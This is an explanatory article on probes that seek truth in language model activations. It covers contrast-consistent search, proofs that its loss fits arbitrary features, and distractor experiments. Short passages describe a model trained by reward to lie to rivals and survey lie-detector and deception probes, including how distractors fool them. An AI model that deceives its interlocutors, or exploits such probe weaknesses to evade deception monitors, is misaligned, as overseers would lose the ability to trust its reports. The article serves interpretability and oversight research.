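# Distractor features in probes for truth in language models: random words, stated opinions and proxies for correctness

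## Probes, contrast pairs and what counts as a distractor

A distractor feature is a property of a text that a probe for truth can learn in place of truth. The probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while reading a text and classifies the text, for example as true or false. Researchers want such probes because a model's own answers are a poor guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human writing repeats human misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters can produce errors that the raters miss. A probe that detected truth from the internal numbers would avoid both problems. But those numbers also encode the text's tone, its last word, the opinions of the people in it and the instructions preceding it. Any of these can correlate with the labels in a particular dataset or stand out more than truth does.

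### Activations and linear probes

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long. This vector is the activation. Write $\phi(x)$ for the activation at the last token of a text $x$, in some chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

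$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of activations, and texts whose activations lie further along it get a higher score. Training adjusts only $\theta$ and $b$, not the language model. In logistic regression, the ordinary supervised version, the researcher labels every text and trains the probe to find the direction that best separates the two classes.

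Most studies in this literature deliberately use linear probes. A linear probe succeeds only where a flat boundary can separate the classes, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calls this success the standard test of whether a model has encoded a feature. But showing that a model encodes a feature doesn't show that it uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense therefore could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for an encoder of the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50 per cent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting with random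 vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy on the same encoder design from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

Those were small encoders, but a recent experiment on larger models points the same way. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) sets up a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival. Reward training produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, and a linear probe recovered the true bit from its activations without error. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A harder push on Qwen2.5-14B raised the share of truthful answers to 57 per cent on trials where the bit was 1. Jayabahu points out that a uniform push cannot show whether the model is really using the bit or is only tilted towards one answer.

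A high probe score shows only that some feature of the activations correlates with the labels. It doesn't show whether the model uses that feature, or whether the feature is the property the labels name.

### Contrast-consistent search on one question

Supervised probes need labels, but a truth probe would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer, and therefore cannot label, reliably. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They argued that because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, truth has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". CCS looks for a direction with these properties.

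Take the question "Are cats mammals?". CCS first turns it into a contrast pair, two copies with opposite answers:

- $x^+$ = "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- $x^-$ = "Are cats mammals? No"

The researcher runs the model on each copy in a contrast pair separately and keeps the activation at the last token. The researcher then trains the probe without labels showing which copy is true.

The two activations differ in at least two ways. One copy is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the second difference is a nuisance. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent and perfectly confident, and it would answer "Yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues thus had a distractor to deal with before they had trained anything. Their remedy, normalisation, needs a whole set of questions. They collect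 the activations of all the "Yes" copies, compute the mean and subtract it from each, then do the same for the "No" copies with their own mean. They also rescale the vectors. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the main critique of the method, divide by the standard deviation, which gives

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+)-\mu^+}{s^+}, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \frac{\phi(x_i^-)-\mu^-}{s^-}$$

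where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and the spread of each half. Subtraction removes whatever all the "Yes" copies share, chiefly the word itself. Truth survives as long as the dataset has a fair mix of questions with each answer, because then some "Yes" copies are true and others false. Anything else that varies from question to question can survive as well.

Training then works on two terms. The consistency term penalises a pair whose probabilities fail to add up to one, and the confidence term penalises a pair in which neither probability is near zero:

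$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The CCS loss is the sum of the consistency and confidence terms, averaged over all questions. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" copy of the cat question and 0.2 to the "No" copy. The consistency term is then $(0.9-0.8)^2 = 0.01$ and the confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Each term penalizes a trivial solution that the other allows. A probe that gives 0.5 to both copies has a consistency term of zero but a confidence term of 0.25, while one that gives 0 to both has a confidence term of zero but a consistency term of 1.

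The confidence term as first published has a small flaw because it rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. A probe forced to give a constant output therefore does best at 0.4, although one would expect symmetry about 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum over $p(x_i^+)$, $p(x_i^-)$, $1-p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$.

To answer the question, CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

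$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + (1-p(x_i^-))\right]$$

For the cats this comes to $(0.9+0.8)/2 = 0.85$, which lies above the threshold of 0.5.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gave exactly 1 to every true copy and 0 to every false one would have zero loss, but so would a probe that did the reverse. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways round and kept the better result, a step that Farquhar and colleagues call truth-disambiguation. This requires labels, though only enough to choose between two options, and it means that a reported accuracy cannot fall below 50 per cent. Burns and colleagues also sketched a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall into opposite clusters, exactly one of them is true, so the sentence that joins them with "and" must be false, and the cluster it falls into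 is the false one. They presented this as possible in principle, for a model that can handle such conjunctions.

### Simpler methods, a ceiling and a floor

Two other methods use contrast pairs, as CCS does, but take less compute and have no consistency loss. The top-component method (CRC-TPC in the original) takes the difference between each pair's normalised activations, $d_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+)-\tilde\phi(x_i^-)$, and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It puts questions with a positive value along that direction into one class and the rest into the other. K-means, which Farquhar and colleagues added to the comparison, sorts the same differences into two clusters by distance. Both methods need the same final decision about which class means "true".

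Logistic regression on the paired activations, trained with the true labels, serves as a ceiling for the results because it shows how well a linear probe can do with supervision. A probe with random, untrained weights serves as a floor. This floor matters because even a random direction can beat 50 per cent accuracy once the experimenter has picked the better of its two orientations.

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, among them film reviews, topic classification and yes-or-no questions about a passage. They left T0 out of the averages because its training had covered nine of the ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2 per cent. The output baseline, which read the answer from the model's own output with the threshold shifted so that the two answers came out equally often, averaged 67.2 per cent, and the labelled ceiling was 83.7. CCS's results varied considerably between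 models. It scored 82.1 per cent on UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, but fell two points short of the output baseline on RoBERTa.

Two further results made the claim attractive at the time. Probes fitted on one task often worked on others with different answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", which suggested that the representation of truth did not depend on the task. And when the researchers put a series of absurd answers before the question (telescopes work by eye beams, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon), UnifiedQA's output accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent while CCS stayed at 83.8. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prefix had little effect on most of the other models and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The drop may therefore come from the oddness of the prompt rather than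 from the model imitating false answers. The paper presented its results as an initial step towards finding out what language models know as distinct from what they say.

The top-component method's score of 70.1 per cent deserves the most attention in hindsight, because it comes within about a point of CCS without using the rule that probabilities must sum to one. The method finds the most salient difference within the pairs, meaning the one that makes the activations vary most across the dataset. Burns and colleagues took the close result as an encouraging sign that truth is salient and therefore easy to find. It could equally mean that these methods return whatever is most salient, which tends to be truth on ordinary benchmark questions. Adding another salient feature to the pairs and checking whether the probe still finds truth would distinguish the two readings.

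### Three relations between a distractor and truth

How much we can learn from a test depends on the share $r$ of examples in which the distractor agrees with the true label. A probe that follows truth perfectly has a ground-truth accuracy of 1 and a distractor accuracy of $r$, while a probe that follows the distractor perfectly has these values reversed.

With an uncorrelated distractor, $r$ is one half. Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of the prompt for a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" for the rest. One copy in a contrast pair reads "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is positive. Banana", and the other gives the sentiment as negative and ends with the same word. A probe that follows sentiment scores 100 per cent on the reviews and 50 on the words, and a probe that follows the words does the reverse. Because these results are impossible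 to confuse, this is the cleanest design for finding out what an unsupervised method picks up. In the original experiment, it was quite often the words. A score near 50 on both means that the probe has found something else, or nothing. A random word is useless for predicting the labels, so it is unlikely to mislead a supervised probe, and logistic regression did well in all of these experiments.

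A correlated distractor is more dangerous because supervision doesn't rule it out either. Its $r$ is close to 1, which makes it a proxy for correctness. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected answers from models in two conditions. Asked "Was the 1969 Moon landing staged on a film set?", the model says yes under the system prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and no under "You are a helpful assistant". Every false answer in the dataset comes with a persona prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a classifier that used only the system prompt would score perfectly. A high score on such data can't show whether the probe found truth, the prompt or a blend of the two, and adding more examples of the same kind won't distinguish these possibilities.

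Jayabahu describes the most extreme case of this and calls it perfect aliasing. In the game with the secret bit, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are identical on every trial with an ally. Fitting a "truth probe" on those trials is therefore the same optimisation problem, with the same labels, as fitting a "prescribed-answer probe", and it produces the same weights. Data from those trials can't determine which name is correct.

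Some training sets hold truth constant. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, trained a deception probe on 306 pairs built from true facts. In one published example, the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris follows the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world"; the other half of the pair uses "honest" instead. The label depends on the instruction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use the same construction and discard the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot learn from whether the statement is true. They argue that this forces the probe to learn the intent that the prompt gives the model. It may, but the wording of the prompt predicts the label just as well.

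An anti-correlated distractor, with $r$ near 0, helps distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks the distractor, because the two tend to rank replies in opposite orders. In one test, von Klinski and colleagues ask the model "What is 7+6?" and tell it to put its answer in square brackets. The correct reply is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong reply is "[11]", which follows it. A probe that tracks truth ranks "(13)" higher, while one that tracks obedience to instructions ranks "[11]" higher.

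Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one, with ties counting one half. If the true items score 0.9 and 0.4 and the false ones 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, and 0 means that every false item scored above every true one. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no threshold. A lie detector that Cundy and Gleave had trained on almost 130,000 responses scored 0.906 on the persona data, where truth and the system prompt agreed, and 0.032 on the bracket test. A score so far below chance is as informative as a high one, because it shows that the probe is closely tracking something in the activations that is inversely related to truth on that test.

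When two candidate labels are always opposites, a probe's AUROCs for them sum to exactly 1. This holds on trials with a rival in Jayabahu's game, where the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the true bit. A probe that scores 0.1 for truth therefore scores 0.9 for the prescribed answer, and the 0.1 is not a sign that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Anti-correlated data expose a distractor only if the probe's orientation was fixed on other data. An experimenter who trains CCS on anti-correlated data and keeps the better of its two orientations will turn an accuracy of 0 per cent into 100 per cent and miss the distractor. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem in an experiment with a character who answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, so they chose the orientation using only texts about other topics.

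### Control tasks address a different worry

Doubts about probes predate the search for truth in language models, and the best-known safeguard comes from work on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reveals structure in the activations or has merely learned the task itself. They assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and trained a second probe to predict these tags. The random tags have no linguistic content, so the probe can only memorise which tag goes with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with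 one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could memorise most of the random tags, its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo's activations.

Later work disputed that the control measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so the control score also depends on the representation. Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language and can leave a fairly trivial task.

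Neither dispute addresses distractors, which would remain a problem even if control tasks worked perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. In the conspiracy theorist example, a linear probe that reads only the system prompt would predict the truth labels perfectly and do badly on random labels. It would therefore count as highly selective, although it has learned nothing about the moon landing. The same is true of a probe that separates "Banana" from "Shed". Both features are in the activations, and a weak probe can find them. Limiting a probe's capacity guards against memorisation but does not steer the probe towards truth.

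A control for this second problem has to look at the dataset. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes models for signs that they saw benchmark questions during training. It keeps the random-label task and adds the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two groups of texts. If that classifier, which has no access to activations, does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it found anything beyond those differences. The check works only for differences that someone thought to include. CCS was supposed to make listing them unnecessary, on the argument that few features besides truth would satisfy its loss.

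## Proofs that the consistency loss fits any yes-or-no feature

Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any set of answers to any set of yes-or-no questions, right or wrong, some probe gives exactly those answers and has zero CCS loss. They also proved that one can change an imperfect probe's answers at will without changing its loss. Both proofs rely only on the two terms of the loss, not on any fact about language models. The consistency term is zero when a pair's probabilities add up to one, and the confidence term is zero when one of those probabilities is zero.

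### Zero loss for every set of answers

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be the correct answer, the answer a certain politician would give, or the result of a coin toss. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that outputs $h$ on the "Yes" copy of a question and the opposite on the "No" copy:

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

Substituting these outputs into the loss gives

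$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[h(q_i) - \left(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\right)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

Since $h$ is either 0 or 1, one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always 0, so the confidence term is zero. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h + (1 - (1 - h))] = h$, so the probe classifies every question by $h$.

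Here is the theorem at work on three questions, with $h$ chosen by tossing a coin:

| Question | Correct answer | $h$ | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (No) |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Yes) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (Yes) |

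The probe gets one answer out of three right and has a loss of zero, as would a probe that got all three right. Three questions allow eight sets of answers and $n$ questions allow $2^n$, and each set has its own zero-loss probe.

The zero-loss probe in Theorem 1 reverses its output when the answer word changes. A plain detector for $h$ would give both copies of a question the same score, because they share the question's features, and two scores of 1 produce a consistency term of 1. Truth also reverses with the answer word, since a copy is true if the "Yes" or "No" at its end matches the correct answer. The property that CCS tests for therefore comes from how researchers build contrast pairs, and any feature of the questions acquires it once a probe combines that feature with the answer word.

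### Changing the answers at the same loss

A real probe's output never quite reaches 0 or 1, so Theorem 1 describes an ideal that training can only approach. Theorem 2 covers probes with any outputs. Take a probe $p$ whose answers are $f_p$, and let $g$ be any other set of answers. Where $f_p$ and $g$ agree on a question, leave the probe's two outputs alone. Where they disagree, replace each output with one minus itself. Farquhar and colleagues write this as

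$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)b + (1-b)a$$

where $a \oplus b$ equals $a$ when $b$ is 0 and $1-a$ when $b$ is 1. The bracket is 1 exactly where the two sets of answers differ.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs on the "Yes" and "No" copies of a question that needs flipping. The consistency term is $(a+b-1)^2$, and flipping leaves it unchanged because $((1-a)+(1-b)-1)^2 = (1-a-b)^2 = (a+b-1)^2$. The corrected confidence term is the square of the smallest of $a$, $b$, $1-a$ and $1-b$. Flipping swaps $a$ with $1-a$ and $b$ with $1-b$, so the smallest of the four stays the same. The averaged prediction changes from $\tilde p$ to $1-\tilde p$, which is on the other side of 0.5. The new probe therefore answers according to $g$ on every question and has the same loss as the old probe.

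The proof omits the case where the averaged prediction is exactly 0.5. Flipping leaves that value unchanged, and since only values above 0.5 count as "Yes", the answer is "No" both times. This matters little in practice because trained probes practically never produce an exact tie.

The cat question from earlier, with outputs of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", shows why the authors corrected the loss before proving the theorem:

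| | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for "Yes" and "No" | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.85 (Yes) | 0.15 (No) |
| Consistency term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Confidence term, original | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Confidence term, corrected | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under the original loss, flipping the probe from the right answer to the wrong one lowers the total from 0.05 to 0.02. Because the original confidence term rewards only outputs near 0, flipping lowers the loss whenever a pair's outputs add up to more than one, raises it when they add up to less, and leaves it unchanged when they add up to one. None of this depends on which answer is correct, so the correction removes nothing that helped CCS find truth. The corrected loss also treats constant outputs symmetrically, with equal minima at 0.4 and 0.6.

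### From existence to training

Both theorems prove that certain probes exist as functions, but CCS uses a linear probe and finds its weights by gradient descent. For a given $h$, there may be no direction in the activations that gives the required outputs. Whether one exists depends on how the model encodes $h$ together with the answer word. If coin tosses determine $h$, the text contains no information about it, so a probe could match it only by memorising its training questions. Even if a suitable direction exists, training may not find it.

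Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that CCS's choice among equally good probes depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a training procedure to one solution rather than another. They write that the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the choice of model can all affect these biases, but they know of no robust argument that any of these factors favours knowledge. The theorems therefore leave open whether CCS succeeds, but they show that low loss can't be the reason if it does, because wrong answers can have equally low loss.

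### How much the loss contributes

The first evidence on this came from the original paper's results. As Farquhar and colleagues note, Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that the top-component method is roughly 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS without using its loss. In the original results, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent and the top-component method 69.2, a ratio of 97 per cent. The 98 per cent figure comes from a related method, which averaged 69.8 and looks for a direction along which the differences form two clumps.

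These ratios somewhat overstate how well the simpler methods do relative to CCS, because guessing already gives 50 per cent accuracy. The 69.2 per cent accuracy amounts to 91 per cent of CCS's gain over guessing. The averages also leave out T0 because its output baseline is inflated, but that reason does not apply to a comparison of two unsupervised probes. On T0, Burns and colleagues report 77.6 per cent for CCS and 58.9 per cent for the top-component method.

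Some algebra explains why the methods come so close. Along a given direction, let $u$ be the position of a question's "Yes" copy and $v$ that of its "No" copy. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(u - v) = E[u^2] + E[v^2] - 2E[uv]$$

The first two terms are large when the copies lie far from zero, which is roughly the confidence condition. The last term increases the sum when the two copies lie on opposite sides of zero, which is roughly the consistency condition. The top-component method picks the direction that maximizes this sum, so it already selects for both properties. A close score is therefore compatible with consistency being useful, and it shows that most of the benefit can be had without a special loss.

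Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms separately. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-2-7b with the full loss, with the confidence term alone and with the consistency term alone, using 30 random starting points for each. They used five datasets on which CCS does well, including statements about cities and two sets of reviews. The full loss gave accuracies between 87 and 100 per cent, the confidence term alone between 81 and 100, and the consistency term alone between 60 and 70. A probe can satisfy the consistency term by answering 0.5 to everything, but two changes to the training that block this solution did not restore the accuracy.

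Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a probe of fixed length can only give outputs near 0 or 1 if the activations spread widely along its direction. On film reviews, probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Probes trained on consistency alone had almost no component along the directions of greatest variance. They had found directions in which the activations vary little, so every probability is close to 0.5 and each pair trivially adds up to about one.

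The same paper contains the best evidence that consistency sometimes matters. With activations from the answer word, the top-component method scored within about a point of CCS on these five datasets. With activations from the full stop after the answer, it fell to 56 per cent on number comparisons, 51 on cities and 53 on Amazon reviews, while CCS had median scores of 92, 98 and 93. The largest difference within a pair at the full stop was evidently something other than truth, but CCS still found truth. This rules out the strongest reading of Emmons's point, that the consistency term contributes nothing.

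Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Their two versions of this measure score between 93 and 99 per cent on the same three datasets when the activations are taken at the full stop. But, much as in Theorem 1, a direction that encodes any yes-or-no feature with opposite signs on the two copies is perfectly consistent by this measure too. The exact form of the loss seems to matter little. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, obtained very similar probe weights from a different loss function and found tentative evidence of better accuracy after retuning it.

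Average accuracies can't show whether two methods give the same answers, so Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS and the top-component method question by question. If two methods are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68 per cent of questions ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). In every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons's view, but the support is fairly weak, since any two probes that read the same activations are likely to get the same hard questions wrong. Their results on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, are more direct evidence about the loss. Across layers, the top-component method and k-means did as well as CCS or better on unmodified prompts.

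### Random probes and failed consistency

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested untrained linear probes with random weights on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. The experiments used datasets where a supervised linear probe reaches at least 90 per cent accuracy. The random probes averaged 75 per cent on some of the easier datasets.

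Choosing the better of a probe's two orientations partly explains this result. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so without that choice the average accuracy would be 50 per cent. If the probes' answers were pure noise, the choice would raise the average on 400 questions only to about 52 per cent. The remaining gain means that many directions in these activations correlate with the correct answers. A co-author of the CCS paper replied that this is further evidence that truth is salient, and that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy still cuts the error rate to a fifth. Both points are fair, and they make 75 per cent the baseline for judging CCS on those datasets.

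Roger then checked whether CCS probes keep their loss low on new questions. Sometimes their loss was above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. The probes often classified both copies of a question as true, or both as false, and had badly overfitted the training data. Their accuracy stayed high because they tended to give more confident outputs for the copy they got right. Such a probe's accuracy can't come from finding a feature that obeys the rules of probability.

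The CCS author answered that an unsupervised method doesn't need low loss on new questions, because one can always include the questions of interest in the training set. This is true of accuracy if the method finds the right clusters. But by Theorem 1, every set of answers can achieve low loss on the training questions.

### Truth as the most salient feature

The remaining case for CCS is the empirical claim that, in ordinary data, truth may be the feature that stands out most in contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues made this claim themselves and offered some good evidence for it. Once normalisation has removed the answer word, truth should be the main difference left between the two copies of a question. CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results varied widely between datasets. One pair barely constrains how a probe answers other questions, so success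 in those cases must come from the structure of the activations. Roger added that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together was about as accurate as separate probes for each, which would not happen if the probes were picking up an unrelated quirk in each dataset.

This defence no longer relies on the original reason for trusting CCS, which was that few features besides truth would satisfy the loss. That reason, if correct, would have applied to questions of any kind. Salience has to be checked separately for each model, dataset and prompt. Checking it requires labels, which are missing for the questions that made an unsupervised method attractive.

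Some evidence also suggests that salience is fragile. Roger found that adding "That's right!" to the end of the input made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer. Logistic regression was unaffected, so the information was still there, but CCS no longer found it. Such endings affected CCS less eight layers earlier, and made no difference on UnifiedQA.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that an unequal mix of correct answers can also impair the method, and points out that Burns and colleagues used only datasets with equal numbers of each correct answer. Balancing a dataset in this way requires knowing the answers. Normalisation may explain the impairment. If 90 per cent of the correct answers are "Yes", most "Yes" copies are true, and subtracting their mean removes much of the truth signal along with the signal for the word "Yes".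 The variance due to truth falls to 36 per cent of its value in a balanced dataset ($4 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$), while other features may keep all of theirs.

CCS has also performed poorly on more recent benchmarks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its accuracy was 67 per cent on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 63 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 53 on Alpaca (judging which of two replies is more helpful). A newer unsupervised method scored 77, 91 and 68. The CCS figures are generous, because the researchers took the best layer and the better orientation. These low scores show that CCS did not reliably pick out truth (or helpfulness, for Alpaca), but they don't show what the probes found instead.

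In 2022, Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, suggested as a fallback that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so a little extra information would be enough to pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree on conceptual grounds. They argue that a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that a person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth is. More consistency rules, for instance about statements joined by "and", would probably not exclude such features. They present this as a conjecture about what models contain.

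Roger's attempt to count the candidate features doesn't establish how many there are. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones, and found at least 20 directions with similar accuracy. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92 to 91 per cent. The CCS author replied that two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions have many planes between them, so the 20 probes may all be sorting the questions in the same way. The accuracies largely support this, since a probe that is right on 92 per cent of questions and another that is right on 91 per cent can disagree on at most 17 per cent. Accurate probes therefore give much the same answers, and a search that keeps only accurate probes can't count the features that would give different ones.

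## Experiments that add random words and opinions to prompts

An experimenter can test whether probes learn a feature that differs from the correct answers by adding such a feature to the prompts and counting how often each probe's output matches it. Farquhar and colleagues did this in three experiments and compared different wordings of a prompt in a fourth. They had proved only that probes for arbitrary features exist, so they still had to test which probes training produces.

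### Four changes to a prompt

Each experiment changes only the text of the prompt. It compares a default prompt, similar to those Burns and colleagues used, with a modified prompt for the same kind of question.

| Experiment | Default prompt | Modified prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | A film review, then "the sentiment of this example is positive" (or "negative") | The same, followed by "Banana" or "Shed" |
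| Stated opinion | As above | The review, then "Alice thinks it is positive" (or "negative"), then "I think it is positive" (or "negative") |
| Implied opinion | Alice picks the right topic in three worked examples, and a fourth text follows | Alice picks the wrong topic in the two examples about companies |
| Wording | A question, a proposed answer, then "True" or "False" | The same, after an instruction to interpret questions literally, with or without a Professor Smith |

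The experiments with random words and stated opinions used three datasets: IMDb (film reviews), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (choosing between two topics for a short text). The implied-opinion experiment used only DBpedia, and the wording experiment used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Farquhar and colleagues got their main results from Chinchilla-70B, a model trained only to predict text, using activations from layer 30 of 80. They repeated the experiments on T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions. These models date from 2020 to 2022 and are far less capable than those in use in 2026. Only T5-FLAN-XXL is even partly like a modern assistant.

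They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every result. For CCS, the seed sets the probe's initial weights. Burns and colleagues had trained probes from ten sets of initial weights and kept only the one with the lowest loss, so their results don't show whether the ten probes disagreed.

The experiments scored each probe against both the true label and the planted feature, because ground-truth accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a probe that has switched to tracking the random word from one that stopped working because of the odd prompt.

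The two accuracies also constrain each other. When the word is independent of the label, the two features call for the same answer on half of the questions and for opposite answers on the rest. Let $a$ be the share of the first half that the probe gets right. On the second half, every answer matches exactly one of the two features, so

$$\text{ground-truth accuracy} + \text{distractor accuracy} = a + \tfrac{1}{2} \le 1.5$$

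A probe therefore can't score above 75 per cent on both. An average of 75 per cent on each over 50 seeds could come from 50 probes that each blend the two features, or from 25 that follow the label and 25 that follow the word. Only the scores of individual seeds can distinguish the two cases, and this distinction mattered for CCS.

### A meaningless word at the end

With default prompts on IMDb, all the unsupervised methods accurately classified Chinchilla's activations by sentiment. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 per cent, and the top-component method and k-means accurately predicted the added word instead. The CCS probes differed only in their initial weights, but a substantial number predicted the word perfectly while others did not.

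Some of the CCS probes matched neither feature. Filan (2024) asked Vikrant Varma, a co-author of the study, what these probes had learned. Varma said the team had looked at the examples in each class and found them hard to explain. Varma attributed the differences between probes to the many local minima of the CCS loss, which are solutions that small changes to the weights can't improve. A probe that happens to start near the direction for the word ends up there. The claim that these methods find the most prominent feature fits the top-component method and k-means well here, but it fits only some of the CCS probes.

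Varma recalled that the probes with lower loss detected the random word. If so, the original practice of keeping the probe with the lowest loss would tend to select a probe for the word instead of the sentiment. Filan plausibly suggested that this happens because a final word is easier to detect than the sentiment of a whole review, especially if some reviews are mislabeled.

Varma's explanation for why a meaningless word would outweigh the sentiment of the review was that Chinchilla is a fairly weak model trained only to predict text. Internet text that suddenly contains a random word may continue strangely, for instance by repeating the word, so responding to the word can help a model predict what comes next. Varma expected instruction-tuned models to be harder to distract. This explanation accounts for the word's prominence, but not for how it can separate the two copies in a contrast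 pair when both contain it. That depends on how the model combines the word with the label.

The results for other datasets and models are mixed:

- On BoolQ, Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern as on IMDb, although accuracy was already fairly low with default prompts.
- On DBpedia, truth stayed more salient than the word. The activations from Chinchilla varied most according to whether the first of the two topics was correct, and the words accounted for the second direction. The top-component method and k-means accordingly did well on the true label, while CCS sometimes found the label and sometimes the word.
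- T5-11B resembled Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, all the unsupervised methods were near chance.
- T5-FLAN-XXL resisted the words better, as Varma's explanation would predict, but some CCS probes still learned them.

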